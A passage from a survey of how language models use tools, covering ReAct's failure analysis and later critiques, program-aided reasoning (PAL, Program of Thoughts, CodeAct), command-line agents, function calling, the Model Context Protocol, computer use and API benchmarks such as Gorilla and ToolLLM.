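These are shares of each method's failures, so multiplying them by its overall failure rate gives a rough estimate for all questions. Invented facts spoiled about 40% of all answers with chain of thought and almost none with ReAct, but reasoning errors rose from about 11% to 34% and useless searches added another 17%, which cancelled out the gain. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only 50 failures per method. A sample of 50 could contain no invented facts even if they caused several percent of ReAct's failures. Invented facts also appeared in the reasoning behind 6% of ReAct's correct answers and 14% of chain of thought's.

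Many of ReAct's reasoning errors were loops, in which the model kept repeating the same thought and action. Suppose a search for a person's name returns only a list of similar titles. The model writes that it needs to search for the name, repeats the search and gets the same list. The context now contains the same exchange twice, and because language models tend to continue patterns, a third repetition becomes even more likely. The harness always took the most probable token, so no randomness could break the cycle. Yao and colleagues suspected that this way of choosing tokens caused the loops and suggested trying others. Allowing more steps wouldn't have helped, since fewer than 1% of the correct HotpotQA answers had taken as many as seven steps.

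Alternating thoughts and actions in a fixed pattern may also have made reasoning worse, because it interrupts an argument after every sentence or two. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between factual accuracy and flexibility, so they combined ReAct with uninterrupted chains of thought.

### Household games and online shopping

ReAct's advantage was much larger on tasks that consist mainly of actions. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated house, with commands such as `go to coffeetable 1` and `take paper 2`. A task might be to examine a sheet of paper under a desk lamp. The house can have more than 50 places to search, and even a skilled player may need more than 50 steps. For each of the six task types, the researchers wrote out three examples and made six prompts, one for each ordered pair of examples. The table shows the percentage of 134 new games that each method won.

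| Method | Average | Best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReAct (six prompts) | 57 | 71 |
| Thoughts in the style of Inner Monologue (six prompts) | 48 | 53 |
| Actions only (six prompts) | not given | 45 |
| BUTLER, trained by imitation (eight runs) | not given | 37 |

ReAct's usually quoted success rate of 71% comes from the best of six prompts, chosen by its score on the test games themselves. Someone picking a prompt in advance could expect about 57%. The comparison with acting alone is still fair, since its 45% also comes from its best prompt. ReAct's worst prompt won 48% of the games, more than the best prompt without thoughts and more than BUTLER, which had learned from about 100,000 expert games for each type of task. When Yao and colleagues gave GPT-3 the prompts that had worked best for PaLM, it won 78%.

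Without thoughts, the model often lost track of what it had done or failed to break a goal into smaller ones. In one game, it kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink that didn't contain one. The version modelled on Inner Monologue could write down its current goal but could not reason about when a goal was complete or where an object was likely to be, and it made mistakes about both. This suggests that free reasoning works better than status reports alone, although the researchers built this version themselves and did not test Huang and colleagues' robot system.

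People could also correct the model by editing its written thoughts. In one game that the model had failed, a person deleted a false sentence from one thought and added hints to another, and the model then completed the task. This took much less work than typing dozens of commands.

WebShop, the other test of this kind, is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products. The model is asked, for example, to find a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for under $140, and has to search, choose a product, select options and buy it. With one worked example, ReAct bought a product that met every requirement in 40.0% of 500 cases, against 30.1% for acting without reasoning and 29.1% for a system trained on 1,012 human demonstrations. Reasoning helped mainly in matching vague requests to the wording of product pages. Human experts reached 59.6%, because they looked at more products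 and rephrased their searches more often.

### Why small models needed training

Prompting worked only with a very large model. Yao and colleagues also tried PaLM versions with 8 billion and 62 billion weights on HotpotQA, and ReAct did worse with both than the other three basic methods (direct answers, chain of thought and actions only). ReAct requires the model to learn from six examples how to format commands, how to reason about a result and how to turn that reasoning into the next command. A small model has fewer ways to fail when it answers directly, because it needs none of these skills.

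Fine-tuning reversed the order, and ReAct did best at both sizes. The researchers collected 3,000 ReAct trajectories that had ended in a correct answer, filtering them much as TALM did, and trained the smaller models to reproduce their thoughts and actions. They did the same for the other methods. The model with 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on ReAct, beat every prompting method on the 62-billion model, and the 62-billion model fine-tuned the same way beat every prompting method on the full PaLM.

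The explanation is that a model trained on direct answers or chains of thought learns facts about the particular questions in its training set, which are of little use for other questions. A model trained on trajectories with searches learns a procedure for finding facts, which also works on new questions. The training runs fit this explanation, since models trained on direct answers or chains of thought soon got worse with further training, while those trained on searches kept improving for longer.

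### The dispute over where the gains come from

ReAct became very widely used, and many later agents use its loop of thought, action and observation. But its results on ALFWorld don't show whether the thoughts themselves made it succeed. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024) argued that ReAct succeeds mainly because the examples in the prompt closely resemble the task. In ALFWorld, for example, a model that has to heat an object sees two examples of heating an object.

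The same researchers extended their experiments in Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* They changed the prompt in several ways and compared the results on newer models. PaLM itself was no longer available. The table gives the percentage of ALFWorld games won:

| Model | Actions only | ReAct | All reasoning at the start | Empty phrases as thoughts | Examples of another task |
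| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 6.6 |

ReAct beat acting alone on only two of the four models, and GPT-4 did much worse with the thoughts than without them. Every model except Claude did better when all the reasoning came at the start of each example than when it was spread among the actions. In another variation, the researchers replaced each thought with a phrase like "take a deep breath", which contains no information about the task. Two models did slightly better with these phrases than with real thoughts, GPT-3.5 Instruct did worse, and Claude did much worse.

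The choice of examples affected the results more than any change to the thoughts. When both examples came from another type of task, no model won more than 7% of its games. Just replacing names in the examples with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 27.6% to 1.6%. Given examples of putting one object somewhere, GPT-3.5 Instruct won 52% of the games with that task, but only 9% of the games that required putting two objects there.

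However, some of these failures have a simpler explanation than an inability to reason. The substitute examples did not include the command the model needed. For games about heating an object, they showed how to put an object down, and for games about putting one down, they showed how to examine it under a lamp. When only one of the two examples came from another task, the remaining relevant example was mostly enough for three of the models, which stayed within about seven points of their ReAct scores, but GPT-3.5 Instruct fell to 17.9%.

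ALFWorld also suits a plan made in advance, because nothing in the house changes unless the player changes it. Bhambri and colleagues note that this makes it possible to move all the reasoning to the start. In a Wikipedia search, however, the model can't know in advance which name or date the first article will supply. Bhambri and colleagues did not repeat the experiments on HotpotQA and Fever, where Yao and colleagues had found a small benefit from thoughts.

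Their evidence from WebShop is weaker. None of the six models they tested exceeded 8% with any prompt, compared with 40% for PaLM in the original experiment, and differences between such low scores mean little. They suggest that the scores were low because the randomly chosen instructions no longer resembled the example, but the original prompt also had a single example for 500 varied instructions. A problem with output formats may be at least as likely an explanation. On ALFWorld, GPT-4o won no games because it added explanations to its commands that the harness couldn't parse, and the researchers chose not to adapt the harness.

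Similar examples also can't explain the original gap between 45% and 71%, because the prompt without thoughts used the same examples as ReAct. The thoughts therefore did help PaLM on ALFWorld. But the later experiments show that adding thoughts to a prompt doesn't help every model. GPT-4's loss of 43 points is far too large to be chance, even with only 60 games, though Claude's gain of 13 points could be. The thoughts also didn't reliably guide the next action. After writing a thought, GPT-3.5 Instruct produced an invalid action 40% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so about 80% of the time.

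### Reasoning between tool calls in current models

Developers have since stopped relying on handwritten examples to prompt this kind of reasoning. An intermediate stage was the "think" tool that Anthropic described for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model. The tool only gives the model a place to write a thought between other tool calls, which is close to ReAct's original idea. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length before responding, but the tool let it stop and consider information that arrived later.

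Anthropic tested the tool on τ-bench, which simulates customer service with detailed company policies. On airline tasks, the tool raised the share of successful attempts from 37% to 57% when the prompt also contained examples of how to reason about such requests. The gain was smaller without them, so good examples still mattered on hard tasks, as they had for ReAct. On the easier retail tasks, the tool alone raised the share from 78.3% to 81.2%. Anthropic later recommended using the model's built-in thinking instead in most cases.

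With current Claude models, a developer doesn't need to provide a thinking tool or worked examples. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* gives the example of a user who has sold 150 units at $50 each and wants to compare the revenue with the monthly average. A model that thinks only at the start plans both steps, calls a calculator, queries a database and writes the answer. A model using what Anthropic calls interleaved thinking also writes a thought after the calculator returns $7,500 and another after the database returns an average of $5,200. Both versions can make several calls in a row, and both correctly answer that the revenue is 44% above average. The extra thoughts matter more when a result is unexpected and the original plan no longer fits.

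According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model decides for each request whether to think, and a developer can make it think more or less often through an "effort" setting. When the harness sends back a tool result, it must also return the model's earlier thoughts, complete and unchanged. This matches ReAct's definition, in which a thought becomes part of the context for every later step. If a developer forces a tool call, the model makes the call without thinking first. Some of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, reject such requests.

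Since the prompt contains no demonstrations, a model has to learn this behaviour in training. *DeepTool* (2026), for example, generates training examples that alternate thinking, action and observation, and deliberately introduces disturbances so that the model learns to correct itself. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward individual actions, because a reward for the final outcome alone gives too little guidance. ReAct's prompts for ALFWorld, by contrast, contained only valid actions, so they never showed the model how to recover from an invalid one.

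*AIR* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to models that read images as well as text and can run code while they reason. On the questions where a model alternated between reasoning and running code, average accuracy rose from 42.6% to 52.5%. Training can also encourage too many tool calls. When models in the *AIR* experiments called tools excessively for a long time, their output became increasingly random until training collapsed.

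## Programs as tool calls

ReAct's three Wikipedia commands each did one thing. A program interpreter, which runs code in a language such as Python, is much more general. It can carry out any computation that the model can write as code, so developers don't have to build a new tool for each task.

A single call can also contain many steps. Suppose a user wants the cheapest hotel near Basel, where some prices are in euros and others in Swiss francs. If the model has one function that finds hotels and another that converts currencies, it can write:

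```
prices = {}
for hotel in find_hotels("Basel"):
    prices[hotel["name"]] = convert(hotel["price"], hotel["currency"], "EUR")
print(min(prices, key=prices.get))
```

The loop calls the converter once per hotel and stores the results in `prices`. The last line prints the name of the cheapest hotel, and only that name enters the model's context. If the model wrote each call separately, it would need one call for the search and one for each conversion, and every result would enter its context.

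### PAL: one problem solved twice

In *PAL* ("Program-Aided Language Models"), Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had a model write its reasoning as a Python program. In one of their problems, a bakery bakes 200 loaves, sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and gets 6 unsold loaves back from a grocery store, and the task is to find how many loaves are left.

With chain of thought, the model added 93 and 39 to get 132, then calculated 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. With PAL, it wrote a program that amounts to this:

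```
baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
returned = 6
answer = baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon + returned
```

Python ran the program and returned 74, which is correct. The chain of thought reached 62 because the model subtracted the returned loaves instead of adding them. Its arithmetic was correct, and Python would also have returned 62 if the program had subtracted them. In this example, the program gave the right answer because the model set the problem up correctly, which an interpreter can't do for it.

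PAL requires no training. The prompt contains a few worked examples whose solutions are programs. The examples omit the final answers, so the model learns to let Python compute the result. The harness runs each finished program once.

### Results on 13 tasks

Gao and colleagues tested PAL on eight sets of school math problems, three sets of questions about objects, tables and dates, and two tasks that a programmer could solve with a fixed procedure. They used OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a model trained on code, and took over the examples from earlier chain-of-thought prompts where these existed. PAL beat chain of thought with the same model on all 13 tasks. This selection shows the percentage of correct answers:

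| Task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | PAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school math) | 19.7 | 65.6 | 72.0 |
| GSM8K with large numbers | 5.0 | 23.1 | 61.2 |
| Colors of objects in a row | 75.7 | 86.3 | 95.1 |
| Dates | 49.9 | 64.8 | 76.2 |
| Counting objects of one kind | 37.6 | 73.0 | 96.7 |

The counting task shows how the model and Python divide the work. Given a list that includes a chair, two potatoes, a cabbage and three fridges, the model has to identify the vegetables and write them into the program with their quantities. Python then adds up the quantities.

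The paper's best-known result is PAL's 15-percentage-point lead on GSM8K over Google's PaLM, which scored 56.9% with chain of thought. More than half of that lead came from the choice of model, since PAL used code-davinci-002, which scored 65.6% with chain of thought, and the programs added the other 6.4 points. When the researchers took a majority vote among 40 attempts, PAL's lead over chain of thought with the same model shrank to 2.4 points.

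Gao and colleagues tested whether the format or the interpreter was responsible by having the model write the program and then state the result itself. The model got only 23.2% right, so they conclude that the main benefit comes from the interpreter. However, these programs contained formulas without intermediate results, so the model had to work out the whole answer in one go. Chain of thought is a fairer comparison because it includes intermediate results.

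Descriptive variable names also mattered, although they make no difference to how Python runs the program. Replacing names like `bagel_cost` with single letters lowered the GSM8K score from 71.8% to 59.0%, below chain of thought. PAL needs a model that can program. With text-davinci-001, an older OpenAI model, chain of thought solved 26.5% of the problems and PAL solved 8.6%. With its successor, PAL scored 19 points higher than chain of thought.

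### Large numbers

To make the version with large numbers, Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each GSM8K question with a random number of up to seven digits. Accuracy fell by about 11 points with PAL and by more than 40 with chain of thought. In 16 of 25 cases they examined, the model wrote nearly the same chain of thought for both versions, so most of the new errors were probably in the arithmetic. For a 5% discount on a $140 bag, for example, it took 95% of the price and correctly answered $133. When the price was $3,921,772.07, it again took 95%, but its answer was about $5,000 too high.

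The 38-point gap may be slightly exaggerated because PAL's own programs produced part of the answer key. For the 71% of questions that PAL had originally solved, the researchers put the new number into its program and recorded the output as the correct answer. A program that had reached the original answer by luck would therefore be marked correct again, though the researchers checked 25 programs and found no such case. Some of the new questions are also absurd. In one, a bumper car rink has 75 cars, of which 9,318,738 are red, so the correct number of yellow cars is a large negative number.

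### Program of Thoughts and Code as Policies

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) published nearly the same method in the same month, in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*. On seven sets of math and finance questions, programs raised code-davinci-002's average score from 56.7% to 68.9%. The gain was largest on questions about company finances, where amounts often run into the millions. On GSM8K, using a calculator to correct the equations in a finished chain of thought raised the score from 63.1% to 65.4%, while programs raised it to 71.6%. Unlike the calculator, a program can repeat a step 50 times or use a software library to solve a cubic equation. Programs also helped GPT-4, a much stronger model, raising its GSM8K score from 92.0% to 97.2%.

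Two months earlier, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, had used the same idea to control robots. SayCan's language model could only choose from a list of skills that the robot had already learned, so "move the Coke can a bit to the right" would have required a skill for moving things a bit to the right. In Code as Policies, the model writes a program that closes the gripper on the can, reads the gripper's position, adds 0.1 to one coordinate and moves it there. Programs can also react to what the robot sees. Told to move right until it sees an apple, the model wrote:

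```
while not detect_object("apple"):
    robot.set_velocity(x=0, y=0.1, z=0)
```

The robot checks its camera on every pass through this loop, without running the language model again. In ReAct, each check would have been a separate action.

### Wrong programs that run

An interpreter can run a program without error even when the program is the wrong one for the question. Chen and colleagues examined 198 answers marked wrong on a test of questions about financial reports. In 47% of them, the program contained a wrong value, such as a figure from the wrong row of a table. In 33% the procedure was wrong, in 15% both were, and the remaining 5% were actually correct. None was a calculation error. Longer tasks have the same weakness. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* that running some steps as code can reduce particular kinds of failure,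 but that an early misreading can still affect every step after it.

Python reports some mistakes, such as using an undefined variable or dividing a word by a number. PAL did not use these reports, because its harness ran each program only once, after the model had finished writing.

Generated code can also do damage that a calculator can't, such as deleting a directory. Chen and colleagues therefore blocked programs from loading additional modules, and Liang and colleagues' harness rejected any code that would load them. These restrictions also make the interpreter less useful.

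### Code or structured calls

By 2023, most agents wrote each action as a function call, which names one tool and gives its arguments in a fixed format such as JSON. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposed writing every action as Python code instead, a method named CodeAct. The harness runs the code and returns the output or error message, which the model can use to correct its program or write the next one.

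"Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents" compared tool calls written in Python, JSON and a plain text format on 17 models. The main test had 82 tasks, such as planning a trip, that typically required several calls to several tools. The best model, a GPT-4 version from November 2023, solved 74.4% of them with Python, 52.4% with JSON and 53.7% with text. It needed an average of 5.5 turns with Python and more than 7.5 with the other formats. Python was best, or tied for best, for 12 of the 17 models, but most of the openly available models solved so few tasks that the ranking of formats for them means little. The test stopped every attempt after 10 turns, which favors a format that fits more work into each turn.

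On another test, which required only one call, the same GPT-4 version scored 82.7% with JSON and 76.7% with code. Code's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from combining calls.

Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*, repeated the comparison on 14 newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of them, but its average score was slightly lower, 77.0% against 78.6%. This was because three older OpenAI models wrote the characters `\n` where a line break belonged, so any program longer than one line failed. Without those three, the averages are 82.3% for code and 78.0% for JSON. When a task required 100 separate calls at once, Claude Sonnet 5 never managed to list them all in JSON but succeeded with code. The test still leaves out much of what code is good for, because its tools only repeat their inputs and no call can depend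 on a real result.

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, used tools that return real data, in a simulated company with 42 tools for invoices, calendars, customer records and the like. The percentages are shares of 119 tasks that each of three openly available models completed:

| Model | Structured calls | Code | Code, without descriptions of results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
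| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6 | 89.1 | 66.4 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1 | 55.5 | 16.0 |

Code also reduced token use by 70% to 90%, partly because the model looked up the tools it needed instead of having every tool's description in its context. Gemma's small gain in completed tasks could be due to chance.

The last column shows a weakness of code. The hotel program above works only if `find_hotels` returns a list whose entries have fields named "name", "price" and "currency". A model that puts several calls in one program has to know this format in advance, while a model that makes one call at a time can see each result before writing the next call. When Rai removed the descriptions of what each tool returns, two of the three models did worse with code than with structured calls.

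The test with the strongest model used simulated robots. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, Si, Bi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control them on 700 tasks, using the same basic functions either through separate calls or in Python programs. It completed 63.1% of the tasks with separate calls and 71.7% with programs. On tasks it solved both ways, programs halved the number of times the model had to run. Each attempt had a limit on model runs but not on robot movements, so programs could fit in more retries, which may account for some of the gain.

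### From the interpreter to the command line

A command line is an even more general tool than a Python interpreter. Commands typed into it can start any program on a computer, including Python, and search, change or delete files. A coding agent uses it much as a programmer would, reading the files that seem relevant to a bug, editing one, running the project's tests and using any error messages to decide what to change next.

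At first, models needed help using a command line. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) reports that the developers of SWE-agent, an early coding agent, found that special commands for viewing and editing files raised its SWE-bench score by 10.7 points over a plain command line. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source software projects. A later agent, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code and gives the model only a command line, yet it solves over 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people have checked.

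Yang and colleagues then directly tested how the choice of tools affected two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They gave each agent its full set of tools, a command line plus tools for reading files, or a single tool for running code. Success rates differed by less than three percentage points. Costs varied more, but no set of tools was cheapest throughout. On SWE-bench, Codex cost about 20% less with the single tool than with its full set, while Claude Code cost 14% more, a difference that could be due to chance.

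The same method now works for tasks other than programming. In the Microsoft study *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave models 174 tasks in a simulated software company. The models had to use several online services and sometimes get information from simulated coworkers. With 60 purpose-built tools, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed 24% of the tasks. It completed 30% when it could combine the same tools in programs, and 51% when it had only a command line. Giving it the 60 tools in addition to the command line didn't help. The researchers had built the tools themselves, so a better set might narrow the gap. On tasks from banking, consulting and law, the command line's advantage was much smaller, at 30% against 24%.

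Programs limited to the 60 tools were only slightly better than separate calls, so most of the gain in the simulated company must have come from what else the command line allows. With a command line, an agent can write whatever small program a task requires, but it can also run commands that nobody has approved. Mak and colleagues therefore recommend giving the agent a command line when it can be isolated from other systems, and limiting its programs to a fixed list of tools when security rules restrict what it may do.

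## How tool calls became a standard interface

Each research group that connected a model to tools had its own notation. The GSM8K calculator used double angle brackets, TALM used vertical bars and ReAct used commands like `search[entity]`. A programmer connecting a model to a company's booking system had to invent another notation, write worked examples or collect training data, and write code to find the calls in the model's output. Between October 2022 and November 2024, writing a short description of the tool in a standard format replaced most of that work.

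### Descriptions in the prompt

LangChain, an open-source programming library that Harrison Chase released in October 2022, let programmers add a tool without any training. They supplied a name, a sentence about what the tool was good for, and the code to run. The library then put lines like these into the prompt:

```
Weather: useful for finding the current weather. Input: the name of a city.
Calculator: useful for arithmetic. Input: an expression such as 12*8.
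```

The rest of the prompt asked the model to write a thought, the name of a tool and the tool's input on separate labelled lines. This was ReAct's format without its worked examples. The examples were unnecessary because developers had by then fine-tuned models to follow written instructions, and a tool description is a kind of written instruction. Hobbyists used the same idea in programs such as Auto-GPT, which called a model repeatedly to work towards a goal.

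This approach was unreliable because the model hadn't been specifically trained to use the format. If it wrote "I'll look up the weather in Turin" instead of the labelled lines, the library found no call to run.

OpenAI brought tools to ordinary ChatGPT users in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), twelve companies, including Expedia, OpenTable and Wolfram, built the first plugins. Each plugin gave ChatGPT access to a company's API (application programming interface), the commands a service offers to other programs. That company wrote a specification of the API and a short file with two descriptions of the plugin, one for people and one for the model. Users chose their plugins at the start of a conversation, and the harness put the documentation for those plugins into the context.

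OpenAI also ran two plugins of its own, a browser that could retrieve pages but not submit forms and a Python interpreter without internet access. In the announcement, OpenAI predicted that open standards would emerge for presenting applications to AI systems. It closed the plugin system in 2024, but an open standard of this kind existed by the end of that year.

### Function calling

In June 2023, OpenAI released function calling for programmers who used its models in their own software. The programmer declares functions in JSON Schema, a standard format for specifying which fields a piece of JSON must contain and the type of each value. According to *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), OpenAI had fine-tuned new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to detect when a request needed a function and to write JSON that matched the declaration. The programmer Simon Willison described the feature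 as effectively an implementation of the ReAct pattern. Unlike Toolformer's training, OpenAI's fine-tuning taught a general skill, so the models could call functions that weren't in their training examples.

Suppose a user asks what the weather is like in Boston. The function below follows an example in OpenAI's announcement, and the weather data are invented.

**Declaration.** Along with the question, the programmer's software sends the model this description:

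```
{
  "name": "get_current_weather",
  "description": "Get the current weather in a city",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "location": {"type": "string", "description": "Name of the city"},
      "unit": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
    },
    "required": ["location"]
  }
}
```

Both arguments are strings. The model must supply a location and may supply a unit, which must be one of the two listed.

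**Call.** The model writes JSON instead of an answer:

```
{"name": "get_current_weather",
 "arguments": {"location": "Boston", "unit": "celsius"}}
```

The harness validates the call by checking that the text is valid JSON, that a function with this name exists, that `location` is present and that `unit` has a permitted value. A call with `unit` set to "kelvin" would fail, and the harness could return an error message so that the model can try again.

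**Execution.** The harness runs the programmer's own function, which asks a weather service about Boston. The model takes no part in this step.

**Result.** The harness adds a message to the context, marked as the output of a tool:

```
{"temperature": 4, "unit": "celsius", "sky": "light rain"}
```

In the version of this loop in Lambert's *Tool Use and Function Calling*, the message also includes the call's ID. If the user had asked about Boston and Chicago, the model could have made two calls at once, and the IDs would show which result belongs to which city.

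**Answer.** The harness runs the model again on the longer context. The model writes that it is 4 °C in Boston with light rain. Since this output contains no tool call, the loop ends and the user sees the text.

Fine-tuning made correct JSON likely but didn't guarantee it. Lambert notes that production systems now enforce it through constrained decoding, in which the program that picks each token rules out any token that would break the schema. After `"unit": "`, for example, the program permits only tokens that lead to "celsius" or "fahrenheit". This guarantees the form of a call, but the model can still enter Boston when the user meant another city.

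### Many applications and many tools

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses "tool use" and "function calling" as synonyms, as people often do. Lambert uses "tool use" for the general method and "function calling" for the form in which the arguments must fit a declared schema. By these definitions, WebGPT's browser commands were tool use but not function calling.

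One of OpenAI's examples doesn't quite fit either definition. A developer can declare a function called `extract_people_data`, with fields for names, birthdays and places, and give the model a Wikipedia article. The model fills in the fields, and the developer gets a list of people without running any function.

Function calling standardized how a model calls a tool, but not how an application connects to one. Each team that wanted its chat program to read files from Google Drive had to write its own connector. With 20 applications and 50 services, connecting every application to every service takes 20 × 50 = 1,000 connectors. If they all follow one protocol, each application and each service needs only one adapter, for a total of 20 + 50 = 70.

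Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, from November 2024, presented a protocol, known as MCP, for connecting applications to services. A service's adapter is called an MCP server, and an application connects to it through an MCP client. A server can offer tools, read-only data and prompt templates. Anthropic published ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and several other systems. The first version worked with Anthropic's desktop application. Willison (2024) explained that this application ran the servers as separate programs on the user's computer and exchanged messages with them.

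With MCP, the weather question takes two extra steps. Before the conversation, the client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns the name, description and argument schema of its weather function. The application copies these into the model's context as an ordinary function declaration. When the model writes a call, the client forwards it to the server as a `tools/call` request, and the server fetches the weather and sends back the result. The model's part is the same as before and requires no information about MCP, so the application's developer can switch to another company's model without changing the server. Lambert's example weather server takes about two dozen lines of Python.

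Competing companies began to back the Model Context Protocol in 2025. OpenAI adopted it in March, and Google announced in April that it would follow, according to TechCrunch reports listed in Wikipedia's *Model Context Protocol*.

MCP makes tools easy to add, which can leave a model with too many. Every declared tool takes up space in the context, which is partly why Rai's agents used so many fewer tokens when they looked up tools as needed. Models can also confuse tools with similar descriptions. Connecting a server also brings text from strangers into the context, which makes prompt injection possible.

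### Operating a screen

Many programs have no API, or none that their users are allowed to connect to a model. A clerk at an insurance company, for example, might have to copy claims from a spreadsheet into a thirty-year-old database through an on-screen form. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (October 2024) presented a way for a model to use such programs through the screen. The model receives a screenshot and responds with an action, such as moving the cursor, clicking or typing text. The harness performs the action and sends a new screenshot.

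Willison (2024) pointed out in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* that the developer has to provide the computer and send the screenshots. The mouse and keyboard are technically still a tool with a declared format, but one declaration covers every program on the machine, so nobody has to write a separate description for a spreadsheet or a database.

This revived the approach of *World of Bits*, but with a general language model instead of an agent trained for the purpose. It worked badly at first. On OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9% using only screenshots, while the next-best system completed 7.8%. Claude's score rose to 22.0% when it could take more steps. Anthropic warned that the model still had trouble with scrolling, dragging and zooming.

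Newer models have since surpassed those figures. Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, lists Claude Mythos Preview's 85.4% as the best score on OSWorld and GPT-5.6 Sol's 62.6% as the best on its successor, OSWorld 2.0. OpenAI reports that its later model, GPT-6 Astra, set a new record for operating computers and browsers.

Function calls still have advantages where they are available. A model can get the weather with one call instead of perhaps half a dozen clicks. It also has no buttons to misread, and a program can validate the call.

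### Choosing among thousands of interfaces

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an API as "just another language to learn" for a language model. Early tests with large collections of APIs suggest that models found it easier to read a description than to recall an API from memory or find the right one, both of which they did badly.

In *Gorilla* (2023), Patil, Zhang and colleagues collected 1,645 calls that load machine-learning models from three online libraries. GPT-4 wrote ten requests for each call, such as a request to turn recorded speech into text. The researchers kept some of these pairs of requests and calls for testing and fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights on the rest. They named the fine-tuned model Gorilla.

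To grade an answer, a program broke the call down into its parts and compared them with the collection. If they matched no entry at all, the call counted as invented. If they matched the wrong entry, it counted as an ordinary error. The table shows percentages for two of the libraries, without any documentation in the prompt:

| Model | Torch Hub: correct | Torch Hub: invented | TensorFlow Hub: correct | TensorFlow Hub: invented |
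| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 48.4 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4 | 38.7 | 36.6 | 18.2 | 78.7 |
| Claude (first version) | 18.8 | 65.6 | 9.2 | 88.5 |
| Gorilla | 59.1 | 7.0 | 83.8 | 5.4 |

In the speech example, GPT-4 named a model that didn't exist. The comparison favors Gorilla because it had trained on these libraries, while the other models had to recall exact names from whatever their training data contained. The results are good evidence that a model shouldn't write calls from memory, but weaker evidence that Gorilla was better at using tools.

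Documentation helped only if it was the right entry. When a version of Gorilla trained without documentation was given entries found by an ordinary search method, its accuracy on Torch Hub fell by 21.5%, because the search often returned the wrong entry and the model followed it. Training with retrieved documentation in the prompt made Gorilla better at using it.

Gorilla's test covered only single calls and never ran them. *ToolLLM* (Qin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used real services from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. The researchers started with 53,190 APIs and kept 16,464 after removing unreliable ones. These covered subjects from sports to finance. ChatGPT wrote requests that needed one or more of the APIs, then tried to fulfil them through function calling, which OpenAI had released weeks before. The researchers kept 126,486 successful solutions, involving 469,585 real calls, and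 fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight LLaMA 2 model on them to create ToolLLaMA.

ReAct often failed on these requests because one bad call led to others. Qin and colleagues therefore added a function for giving up. When the model calls it, the harness returns to an earlier point in the attempt and asks for a different next step. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model fulfilled:

| Model | ReAct | With backtracking |
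| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 57.2 | 71.1 |
| ToolLLaMA | 29.0 | 66.7 |
| ChatGPT | 40.2 | 64.8 |
| text-davinci-003 | 16.5 | 43.1 |
| Claude 2 | 6.8 | 22.6 |
| Vicuna and Alpaca | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Vicuna and Alpaca, LLaMA models fine-tuned for conversation, failed completely, which shows that chat training alone didn't teach tool calling. Backtracking uses more computation, but the extra computation explains only part of its benefit. In a preliminary test with ChatGPT, plain ReAct fulfilled 35.3% of requests. Repeating ReAct until it matched backtracking's computation raised that to 44.5%, while backtracking fulfilled 63.8%.

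ChatGPT also did the grading and agreed with human graders 87.1% of the time, so differences of two or three points between models mean little. In most of these tests, the harness gave the model the APIs that the request had been written for. When a separate network instead picked five candidate APIs from the whole collection, ToolLLaMA did just as well, at 67.3%. Qin and colleagues say this is because many of the APIs were interchangeable and the network sometimes found better ones.

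Finding the right API mattered far more when only one API could do the task. ToolLLaMA had never trained on Gorilla's three libraries. It wrote 86% to 89% of calls to them correctly when given the right documentation, but only 17% to 51% when the network had to find the documentation.

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard grew out of Gorilla and became the usual test for comparing models. It checks the structure of a call without running it, which makes it practical to cover thousands of functions in several programming languages. It also includes requests that none of the available functions can fulfil, for which the model should make no call. By July 2025, its developers found that the best models excelled at single calls but still struggled with memory, long tasks and decisions that depend on changing circumstances. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* describes a fourth version of the test that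 accordingly covers web search, memory and how sensitive models are to changes of format.

### Long tasks in 2026

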